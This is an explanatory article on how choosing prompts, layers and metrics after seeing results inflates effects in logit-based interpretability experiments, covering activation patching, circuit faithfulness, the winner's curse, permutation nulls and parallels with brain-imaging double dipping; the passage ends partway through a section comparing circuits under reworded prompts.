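# Choosing prompts after seeing the results: selection effects in logit-based interpretability experiments

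## What a logit-based experiment measures and which choices it leaves open

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of the work on language models uses one kind of experiment. A researcher writes some prompts, changes either a word in the prompt or the numbers inside the model as it processes the prompt, and records how much the model's scores for possible next words shift. Researchers treat a large shift as evidence that the model represents some concept, or that a particular part of it does a particular job.

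The researcher who reports the result also chose the prompts, the words to score and the comparison. If the researcher settled on these because they produced a large change in the logits, the published number is probably too large, or holds for fewer prompts than readers will assume. This overstatement, which comes from reporting a result because it was the largest of several, is called a selection effect. How large it can be depends on what the experiment measures and how many things the researcher was free to choose.

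### Logits and the difference between two of them

A language model takes in text as tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common name such as " Mary", leading space included, is usually one token, while a rare name may take two or three. Given a prompt, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. That score is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. Writing $z_a$ for the logit of token $a$:

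$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum at the bottom runs over the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for every token and cancels in the ratio of any two probabilities:

$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = e^{z_a - z_b}, \qquad \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = z_a - z_b$$

The logit difference between two tokens is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 0 means the two are equally likely, 1 means the first is about 2.7 times as likely, and 3 means about 20 times. A single logit can't be interpreted this way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that adding 1 to every logit would leave the model's output probabilities unchanged.

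The logit difference doesn't show how likely either token is. A difference of 3 could mean that the model gives one token a probability of 60% and the other 3%, or that it gives them 0.002% and 0.0001%, in which case it would almost never produce either.

### A worked example: indirect object identification

The standard test case is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task to study GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. Its main measure was logit(Mary) minus logit(John). The two names are the answer tokens, the tokens whose logits the researcher compares.

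Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John on a typical prompt. Mary was more likely than John on 99.3% of the prompts. The average probability of Mary was 49%, so a token sampled from the model would be something other than the right name about half the time.

Subtracting John's logit makes sense because the model has to predict a name to complete the sentence, and whatever makes it predict a name raises the logits of both names. The subtraction removes this shared increase and leaves what favors one name over the other.

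All of that concerns behaviour. To find out which parts of the model are responsible, researchers use activation patching. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its logits, and patching means overwriting some of them with numbers from a different run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

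1. Run the model on the clean prompt ("... John gave an apple to") and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt ("... Mary gave an apple to"), where the right answer is now John, and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved in the clean run.

If the output swings back towards Mary, that component carries information that separates the two prompts. The usual score puts the swing on a scale from 0 (no better than the corrupted run) to 1 (fully restored), with LD for the logit difference:

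$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In a hypothetical example, the clean run gives +3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run +1.4, so the score is 4.9 / 7, or 0.7. The researcher then computes this score for every component of interest.

One can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring the behaviour shows that a component was sufficient, given everything else in the run, while breaking the behaviour shows that the component was necessary. If two components back each other up, corrupting only one may change nothing.

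Wang and colleagues used a more targeted kind of patching to assemble a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the task. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Roughly, some heads detect that John occurs twice, others direct attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

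Does the circuit do the work on its own? To check, they knocked out the heads outside it, replacing each activation with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. The name for this property is faithfulness, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it with a baseline added:

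$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit running alone, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything knocked out. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network. The score is above 1 when the circuit's logit difference is larger than the full network's and below 0 when it is smaller than the knocked-out network's, so it is not an ordinary percentage.

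The logit lens is another common technique. It takes a middle layer's activations and treats them as if they were the final layer's. The formula is $\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$, where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, LayerNorm is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally produces the final logits. This gives a ranking of tokens at each layer that often makes intuitive sense. But the lens is correlational, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. It shows which tokens an activation favours without testing whether the model uses them. A token at the top of the list at layer 10 may vanish by the last layer, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains, and information the model does rely on may never appear as a top token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to produce plausible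 predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push the model towards a concept. A common method uses contrast pairs, which are pairs of prompts meant to differ only in that concept. The researcher averages the activations on each side, subtracts one average from the other to get a vector $v$, and runs the model on new text, replacing the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. The shift in the answer tokens' logits measures the effect. The researcher chooses both the strength $\alpha$ and the pairs. If the two sides of the pairs also differ in some other way, such as length, tone, or a repeated word, that difference ends up in the vector along with the concept.

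### The same experiment, choice by choice

Every step above involved a decision. For the indirect object experiment, the table lists what Wang and colleagues did alongside what another careful researcher might have done.

| Choice | In the original experiment | A defensible alternative | Principled default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template (a wording with slots) | 15 sentence frames | Other frames, or an extra sentence in the middle | No |
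| Items (what fills the slots) | Random names, places and objects | Rarer names, other kinds of object | Partly: draw at random from a stated list |
| Answer tokens | The two names in the sentence | The right name against all other names | Here yes, because the task supplies them |
| Corrupted or contrast prompt | Three unrelated names | The same two names with roles swapped | No |
| Layer | Heads in every layer | One layer, or a window of several | Partly: test all and show all |
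| Position | The specific tokens where each head acts | Every token | Partly: match what the circuit specifies |
| Metric | Logit difference, with probability alongside | Accuracy | Mostly yes: logit difference |
| Model | GPT-2 small | Any other | No |
| Exclusions | Names longer than one token | Prompts the model gets wrong | No |

The metric is the choice with the strongest case for a default. Both Zhang and Nanda and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference, because each component adds its contribution to a running total that becomes the logits, so effects add up on that scale. They don't add up in probabilities, where the same +2 on a logit can mean a rise of 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count letters, gives much the same reason for scoring its patching in logits. A known flaw of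 the logit difference is that a patch that only damages the model tends to flatten its predictions, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and so raises the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at each answer's logit separately to catch this.

GPT-2 small's measured accuracy depends partly on the metric. The model gives Mary a higher logit than John 99.3% of the time. Mueller and colleagues let the model generate its top answer and scored it at 92%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The prompts also differ, so the metric does not explain the whole gap, but a researcher could find a defensible figure either for calling the model nearly perfect at this task or for studying its failures.

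Zhang and Nanda recommend making the corrupted prompt by swapping in a similar token rather than adding random noise, because noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. This leaves open which token to swap, and the choice changes what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda go through the options for the store sentence. Replacing a name traces where the model represents name values. Swapping which person gives and which receives traces both the identity and the position of the indirect object, and changing all the names picks up nearly everything relevant. Mueller and colleagues even say that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task.

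The answer tokens are easy to choose here because the sentence contains both names. The choice is harder when the experiment measures whether a model would answer "yes", because that word exists as several tokens, with and without a leading space or a capital letter. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) adds up the probabilities of these variants and, for the Chinese model Qwen, includes the Chinese equivalents. Another researcher might reasonably use only " yes".

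The knockout procedure also involves choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six, including whether to knock out whole components or single connections and what value to put in their place. No two of the seven earlier papers they examined used the same combination. When they re-scored the indirect object circuit under other settings, the 87% score could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. They identify a default in some cases, such as knocking out connections to test a circuit of connections, but in other respects they see no clearly correct method.

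If each of the nine choices in the table had only three defensible options, there would be 3⁹, or 19,683, possible combinations. Each combination is a specification, and a typical paper reports a handful.

### Fishing, and analyses that would have gone otherwise

Psychologists have argued about this problem for longer. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to drop and which measures to combine. In roughly 30 articles, they found that researchers had excluded reaction times as "too fast" if they were under 100 milliseconds, or 150, or 200, or 300. A researcher could justify any of these cut-offs. Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 undergraduates and used such freedoms to "find" that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by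 the Beatles made people nearly a year and a half younger. In their simulations, combining four common freedoms raised a nominal 5% false-positive rate to 60.7%. They argued that this can happen without malice, when a decision is ambiguous and the researcher wants a particular result.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, thought the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" had done harm, because honest researchers heard an accusation they knew was false and stopped listening. Write $y$ for the data, $\varphi$ for all the choices in the analysis and $T$ for the resulting test. Fishing means computing $T(y;\varphi_j)$ for many different $\varphi_j$ and reporting the best. Gelman and Loken were worried about a less obvious problem, forking paths, in which the researcher computes a single $T(y;\varphi(y))$ but the choices depend on the data, so other data would have led to another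 analysis. A researcher who ran only one test may not notice this dependence. Fixing $\varphi$ before seeing $y$, as pre-registration requires, prevents both problems.

Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. A pattern found only in men could be explained by the theory that men are more ideological, and one found only in women by the theory that women are more sensitive to context. Because one hypothesis fits many possible findings, whichever one the researchers get will look like the one the theory predicted.

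A researcher might write a contrast pair, see hardly any shift in the logits, and reread the prompts. One turns out to be two tokens longer than the other. This is a real flaw, so they fix it, get a large shift, and report the corrected pair. The correction was sound, and they weren't searching for a pair that gave a large shift. But they would probably never have counted the tokens if the first pair had given one.

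Choosing prompts after seeing the results is quick and cheap, and it leaves no trace. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes how researchers running behavioural experiments often refine prompts in response to the model's outputs, since another run takes seconds and costs pennies. The same applies to interpretability experiments. With the model and prompt fixed, logits are the same on every run, apart from rounding, so an exact replication will succeed even when the finding is a fluke of which prompts the researcher happened to write and keep.

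Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity matters little when differences are large, samples are big and measurement is precise. An average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts meets these conditions, at least for the claim that GPT-2 small gives Mary a higher logit than John in sentences of this type. Multiplicity matters more for a faint shift on a dozen handwritten prompts.

### Three claims that one number can seem to support

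The weakest claim is that the effect exists on this prompt. One run settles it, and selection cannot make it false.

The stronger claim that the effect holds across wordings requires a sample of wordings, and the result applies only to the range sampled. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise say that patching supports no conclusions beyond the distribution of prompts in the experiment. Wang and colleagues tested prompts outside their original distribution by adding a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time ("Mary had a good day"). The average difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred John 23% of the time. The new sentence is more than a rewording because it removes the clue that only John's name repeats, but the change still shows how much the 99.3% figure depended on the templates.

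The strongest claim is that the effect reflects an internal concept, something the model computes and uses wherever the concept applies. A good average over many prompts is not enough to support this claim. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and tracking which object is in which box. A standard circuit search on the mixture returned one circuit, with faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the combined circuit contained two separate mechanisms despite its high scores. They then compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found only 43 in which each variant's circuit also worked for the other. Higher faithfulness also does not guarantee a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes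 circuits of equal size where the more faithful one did worse on held-out prompts, meaning prompts not used in the scoring.

Researchers often offer evidence for the first claim as if it were evidence for the third. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes taking a network apart to see what its pieces do from starting with a concept and looking for pieces that match it. The second approach makes the first and third claims easy to confuse, because the researcher already has a name for whatever turns up. If a vector made from polite and rude sentences shifts the logit of " please", the obvious label is "politeness", but a vector that tracks sentence length or the word "thank" might have produced the same shift.

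## How selecting the largest effect inflates it

Suppose a researcher writes 20 templates, fills each with 25 items, and finds that one template shifts the logits far more than the others. Its effect may be the largest because its items were unusually favourable, or because its wording produces a bigger effect than most wordings. In either case, the result overestimates the concept's general effect, but the remedies differ. A short model shows how much each cause contributes.

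### The best of 20 templates

Write $y_{ti}$ for the effect measured on template $t$ with item $i$:

$$y_{ti} = m + u_t + e_{ti}$$

Here $m$ is the average effect over all the wordings the researcher might reasonably have used, $u_t$ is how far template $t$ departs from that average, and $e_{ti}$ is the further deviation specific to item $i$ in that template. We assume $u_t$ and $e_{ti}$ are independent and normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations $\tau$ (tau) and $\sigma$ (sigma) respectively.

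Rerunning a prompt gives the same logits, so the randomness in $e_{ti}$ comes from which items the researcher happened to draw, such as "Mary and John" rather than some other pair. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a fuller version of this model and treats items and prompt wordings as random because the conclusion is meant to cover all the items and wordings that someone might have drawn.

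With $n$ items per template, item noise gives a template's average a standard error of $s = \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. In an invented example, the concept hardly moves the logits on average ($m = 0.1$ logits), and $\tau = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1.5$ and $n = 25$, so $s = 0.3$.

1. The 20 template averages vary because the wordings differ and because the items do. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.583$.
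2. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87. The best template will therefore show about $0.1 + 1.87 \times 0.583 = 1.19$ logits.
3. Only part of that lead belongs to the template. With normal distributions the expected share is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + s^2) = 0.25/0.34 = 0.735$. On fresh items the same template will give about $0.1 + 0.735 \times 1.09 = 0.90$.
4. A new template had no part in the search, so its expected effect is just $m$, or 0.10.

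The estimate drops from 1.19 to 0.90 on new items because noise had inflated it. It drops much further, from 0.90 to 0.10, on new wordings because the effect is real for the winning template but not typical of other wordings. Retesting the winning template on new items does not detect this second problem, so a careful researcher who does so will see 0.90, conclude that the finding replicated, and still overestimate the effect for wordings in general by a factor of nine.

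Collecting more items doesn't help with this, and in one respect makes it worse. With 2,500 items per template, $s$ falls to 0.03, and the best template shows an effect of about 1.04, compared with 1.03 on fresh items. Noise now inflates the estimate very little, but the researcher is more likely to pick the most extreme wording, so the selected template's true effect is further from the average than before.

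Statisticians call the noise part of this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work it out for systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps whichever rewrite scores best. With $h^2$ for the share in step 3, $\sigma_w$ for the standard deviation in step 1 and $\kappa_K$ for the expected largest of $K$ standard normal draws, the overstatement is

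$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma_w\,\kappa_K$$

which for the invented example is $0.265 \times 0.583 \times 1.87 = 0.29$, as before. Hu and Tang then checked the formula on rewrites by Qwen models, picking the best candidate on a small set of questions and scoring it again on others. Across nine settings, the share of the winner's lead that survived was off from the normal-distribution prediction by 0.064 on average. When they selected on only 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead survived.

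Hu and Tang tested the same instruction on new questions, so they measured only the noise. That is the right comparison for anyone who will keep using the winning instruction, but a researcher who claims that a model represents politeness won't need the winning template again and wants to know about $m$.

A selection effect can arise even with a single template if the researcher would have dropped a disappointing result. Suppose the template's true effect is −0.3 with a standard error of 0.3, and the researcher reports the result only if it is positive, which happens about 16% of the time. By Hu and Tang's calculation, the noise in such a result averages 1.53 standard errors, so the reported effect has the wrong sign and averages +0.16.

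### When the inflation is small

If one candidate is far ahead of the others, it wins nearly every time, and chance has little effect on the choice. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated picking the highest of several candidates and putting an ordinary 90% confidence interval around it. With no signal, the interval contained the winner's true mean less than 1% of the time. With a medium signal it did so 78% of the time, and with a strong signal 89%, close to the intended 90%.

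Some interpretability results would be inflated little by this kind of selection. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) looks for directions in a model's activations that separate, for instance, true statements from false ones, and scores the separation from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). When the researchers chose the best direction on one set of data and scored it on another, the layer they had used came within 0.006 of the best layer for every model and concept (0.961 against 0.967 for truthfulness in Qwen). Searching for the best layer therefore could not have inflated the score much.

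Prompt wording sometimes has little effect. Messing, for example, attributes only 2.7% of the variance on one multiple-choice benchmark to it. But a researcher who has tried only one template cannot estimate $\tau$, so they can't tell whether wording has little effect in their own experiment.

### Why more items cannot replace more templates

The cure for picking the best template is to report the average of all of them. How precise is that average? With $T$ templates and $n$ items in each, it contains $T$ independent template departures and $Tn$ independent item errors, so its standard error is

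$$SE(m) = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Tn}}$$

Only the second term has $n$ in it. However many items the researcher adds, the standard error cannot fall below $\tau/\sqrt{T}$. The invented values of $\tau$ and $\sigma$ give:

| Templates | Items in each | Total prompts | Standard error of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 0.13 |
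| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 50,000 | 0.11 |

Going from 500 prompts to 50,000 within the same 20 templates barely improves on 0.13. Spreading the original 500 prompts over 100 templates helps more and takes no extra compute, though someone has to write the additional templates.

The usual formula for the standard error, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts, does not account for this. For 500 prompts in 20 templates, it gives 0.07 when the true value is 0.13. For 50,000 prompts, it gives 0.007 when the true value is 0.11, so the error bar is about 16 times too short. Messing found the same pattern in simulations, where nominal 95% intervals that ignored prompts and other pipeline choices contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

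Other sciences have their own names for this mistake. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes researchers who take many measurements from each subject and analyse them as if each came from a separate subject. Lazic found clear examples in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for treating the stimuli in an experiment as if no others were possible. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this fallacy to language-model studies that treat one generation as representative of everything a prompt might produce.

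The indirect object experiment used 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence frames. If the logit difference varied across wordings with a standard deviation of one logit, the standard error for the average wording would be at least $1/\sqrt{15}$, or 0.26, however many prompts were used. The measured logit difference of 3.56 is much larger than that, so the main result holds if the 15 frames are a fair sample of the wordings in question. A claimed effect of 0.3 would not hold up, because it is barely larger than the standard error.

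The formula assumes that each template gets its own items. If the researcher puts the same 25 name pairs into every template, a pair that favours one answer can do so in all of them, and writing more templates won't average out this preference. Messing's formula has a separate term for this, which shrinks only as the number of different items grows, so the researcher needs many different items as well as many templates.

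### Counting what was tried

Even if no template has an effect, each has a 5% chance of passing a test at p < 0.05. If the templates are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

| Specifications tried | Expected largest standard normal draw | Largest shift with no true effect (standard error 0.3) | Chance that at least one passes p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
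| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 19% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | nearly 100% |

Real templates are rarely independent. They share a model and often share items, so the same lucky name pairs raise all their results together. If every two templates' results correlate at 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes falls from 64% to roughly 42%, and the winner's expected lead shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - 0.5}$, from 1.87 to 1.32. At a correlation of 1, the templates are in effect a single template, and the chance is 5%. Correlation makes false alarms rarer, but when one occurs, several templates tend to pass at once, which looks like independent confirmation across wordings.

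Twenty templates, ten pairs of answer tokens and 12 layers make 2,400 specifications, and the largest of 2,400 independent standard normal draws averages about 3.5. That is less than double the figure for 20, because the expected maximum grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives an upper bound of this form for studies that compare two neural networks layer by layer and report the best-matching pair. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to search, so they can look more alike for that reason alone. Correlation between neighbouring layers reduces the effective number of comparisons, but the inflation still grows with the size of the search.

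The standard correction for many tries is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tries. It is stricter than necessary when the tries are correlated. It can also fail when the wrong candidate wins, which is when the researcher most needs it. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate with a real effect of 4 standard errors among others with no effect, and used Bonferroni's correction to widen the 90% intervals. The widened intervals contained the winner's true mean 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won.

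### A null that repeats the whole search

Since nobody knows the effective number of tries, it is easier to simulate the search than to correct for it by formula. Destroy whatever relation the experiment is meant to detect, run the entire search again, and see how large a winner comes out. For a steering vector made from contrast pairs, this could go as follows:

1. For each pair, toss a coin to decide which side counts as "polite" and which as "rude".
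2. Build the vector from these scrambled labels.
3. Try it with every template, token pair and layer that was in the original search, and record only the largest shift.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 $B$ times.
5. Count how many of the $B$ scrambled winners were at least as large as the real one. The p-value is that count plus 1, divided by $B + 1$.

Researchers are likely to skip step 3. They may instead scramble the labels only at the winning template, token pair and layer, which compares the largest of 2,400 effects with effects that nobody selected. With only 20 independent templates and no real effect, the winner would still pass that comparison 64% of the time.

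Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a null of this kind on a dictionary of about 32,000 features. Each feature is a direction that a separate network had learned to extract from a Qwen model's activations. They were looking for features that were more active when the model answered introspective questions in a philosophical tone than when it gave practical instructions. With so many features, some will differ between the two groups by chance, so they shuffled the answers between the groups 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference in any feature. A feature's real difference then has to exceed the largest that chance could produce anywhere in the dictionary.

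When the search covers several layers, the same shuffle should apply to all of them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that this preserves the relations between layers within each model while breaking the relation between the two models. The shuffled searches then have about the same correlations as the real one, so there is no need to estimate them.

The correction can change conclusions. Earlier studies had reported that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they get larger. Gröger and colleagues found that this trend largely disappeared on measures of overall similarity once they corrected for the networks' width and for the search over layers, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

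The choice of what to scramble matters, because some nulls are much easier to beat than others. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering vector with three kinds of random vector. The first points in a random direction and matches the real vector only in length. The second is drawn from the eight directions in which the activations vary most, so it is more likely to disturb something the model uses. The third is built from the real contrast pairs with their signs flipped at random, as in the coin-toss procedure above. This null is also imperfect, because a sign-flipped vector can by chance point partly the same way as the real one.

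In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, adding random vectors of matched size reduced the variety of the models' vocabulary by about a third. A steering vector that changes the output compared with no intervention may therefore be doing no more than any vector of that size would.

A more drastic null replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" to their emotions because nobody had corrected for the number of tests. The 2025 paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT, a language model from 2018. Some of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive at p < 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on them did better than chance. Correcting for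 multiple tests should remove the correlations, but it may not remove the classifier's success, because sentences carry some information about sentiment even after passing through random weights. The useful comparison for a classifier is therefore with a random network rather than with chance.

None of this need cost much. Twenty scrambled searches already allow a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, though 999 would be more convincing.

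This kind of null tests whether any template has an effect, but not how much the effect depends on wording. In the invented example, the best template showed an effect of 1.19 logits, while the expected best of 20 with no true effect is 0.56. The template would usually pass the test, and correctly, because its true effect is about 0.90, even though the average effect across wordings is only 0.10.

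### The same mistake in brain imaging

Neuroscientists debated this problem around 2009. A scanner divides the brain into about 100,000 small cubes, called voxels, and researchers often picked the voxels that showed an effect and then measured the effect in those voxels using the same data. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, calls this "double dipping". The analysis is circular because the choice of voxels partly determines the result.

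They demonstrated it on recordings from people who were judging pictures of objects. They used all the data to choose voxels that differed between conditions, then divided the data into one half for training a classifier and another for testing it. The classifier could tell which kind of object people were looking at, and which judgement they were making, with over 90% accuracy. Random numbers put through the same steps produced equally high accuracy. Splitting the data didn't prevent this because the voxels had already been chosen using both halves. When they corrected the selection, accuracy for the judgement fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. Circular analysis had therefore exaggerated one real effect and produced a false one, and the inflated scores did not show which was which.

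Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this type in 57 papers and too little detail to judge in another 20. They didn't conclude that all 57 were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not rest on the distorted number.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, estimated that, given how unreliable brain scans and personality questionnaires are, the two could hardly correlate above 0.74, yet published correlations above that were common. They contacted the researchers behind 55 articles and got details for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the questionnaire and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. To show how much this can inflate a correlation,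 Vul and colleagues compared the temperature on an Alaskan island with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days, kept the stocks that correlated most strongly, and obtained an average correlation of −0.87.

They also distinguished whether a correlation exists from how large it is. If the researchers corrected properly for the number of voxels, a significant result should mean that some correlation exists, but its reported size is still inflated. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed about the inflation and attributed it mostly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. In the logit example, with a standard error of 0.3, a template must show a shift of at least 0.59 to pass p < 0.05, and at least 0.91 after a Bonferroni correction for 20 templates. If the true effect is 0.4, every result that passes is an exaggeration, and the stricter test passes only the largest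 exaggerations. Yarkoni's point is that smaller standard errors would solve this.

Circuit discovery selects in the same way as the voxel studies. A search scores each component or connection by its average effect over a sample of prompts and keeps those with high scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat these scores as estimates and report that they vary widely between prompts. Some components will therefore be kept because they scored high by chance on that sample. If the researcher then measures the circuit's faithfulness on the same prompts, the same chance variation inflates that measurement too.

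### When one good prompt is enough

Sometimes, though, the researcher wants to know the maximum. If the question is whether a model can do something at all, one wording that works is enough, even if 19 others fail, just as someone who understands a question only in French still understands it. Averaging over templates would answer a different question. Neufeld and colleagues treat the winner's own mean as a legitimate quantity to estimate, as when a government tries several programmes and adopts the best. In the statistical model, the target is then $m + u_t$ for the winning template, and the 0.80 logits that come from its wording are part of the finding.

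The noise remains, so the researcher has to count how many wordings were tried and retest the best one. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions by guessing, with a half chance of getting each one right. Its chance of a perfect score with any one wording is 1 in 1,024. But if the researcher tries 200 wordings and the model guesses afresh for each, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 18%. The researcher can then test the winning wording on ten new questions. Because those questions played no part in choosing the wording, the chance of another perfect score by guessing is again 1 in 1,024.

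This defence supports only claims that an ability exists or that an effect occurs under a stated wording. For any claim about other wordings or an internal concept, the results from the other 19 templates also count as evidence. After a long enough search, the winning prompt may also work because of something in its own wording, such as a hint at the answer or a phrase that makes " yes" likely whatever the question. Retesting on new items can't rule this out.

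## Experiments that reword the prompts and keep the task the same

Several groups have rerun interpretability experiments after rewording the prompts and keeping the task the same. Most of them compared circuits rather than the sizes of logit shifts, so their results don't directly give τ, the spread of an effect across wordings. The results do show whether researchers using another wording would have identified different parts of the model, or found a circuit that fails on other prompts.

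Concern about prompt wording is older than circuit research. Around 2020, researchers tested what language models know by having them fill in blanks, as in "Dante was born in ___". *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) raised accuracy on a standard set of such questions from 31.1% to 39.6% by finding more wordings and combining the answers. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar and colleagues, 2021) introduced 328 paraphrases covering 38 kinds of fact and found that models often changed their answer with the phrasing. Wording also affected measures of social bias, many of which compare a model's scores on template sentences that differ only in, say, a pronoun. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) edited such templates without changing their meaning, and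 the resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) points out that checks of this kind are still not standard in circuit research.

### Two ways to compare circuits

One can compare what two circuits contain or what they do. For contents, the usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

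$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 of them score only 0.33, because the 50 shared connections are divided by the 150 distinct connections in the two circuits combined. To score 0.8, they must share about 89.

A researcher can compare what circuits do by finding a circuit with one set of prompts and measuring its faithfulness on another. Two circuits can pass this test even if they overlap very little, which explains much of the disagreement described below.

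### Light rewording

Méloux and colleagues ran circuit discovery repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks included indirect object identification and "greater-than", in which the model should continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They used EAP-IG, which estimates from gradients how much patching each connection would change the output. This is faster than patching the connections one at a time.

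The experiments varied the data in three ways. The bootstrap runs used 100 datasets, each made by sampling prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts were repeated and others dropped out. Other runs used new datasets from the same kind of source, or paraphrases of the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits within each set of runs.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New data | Paraphrase |
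|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

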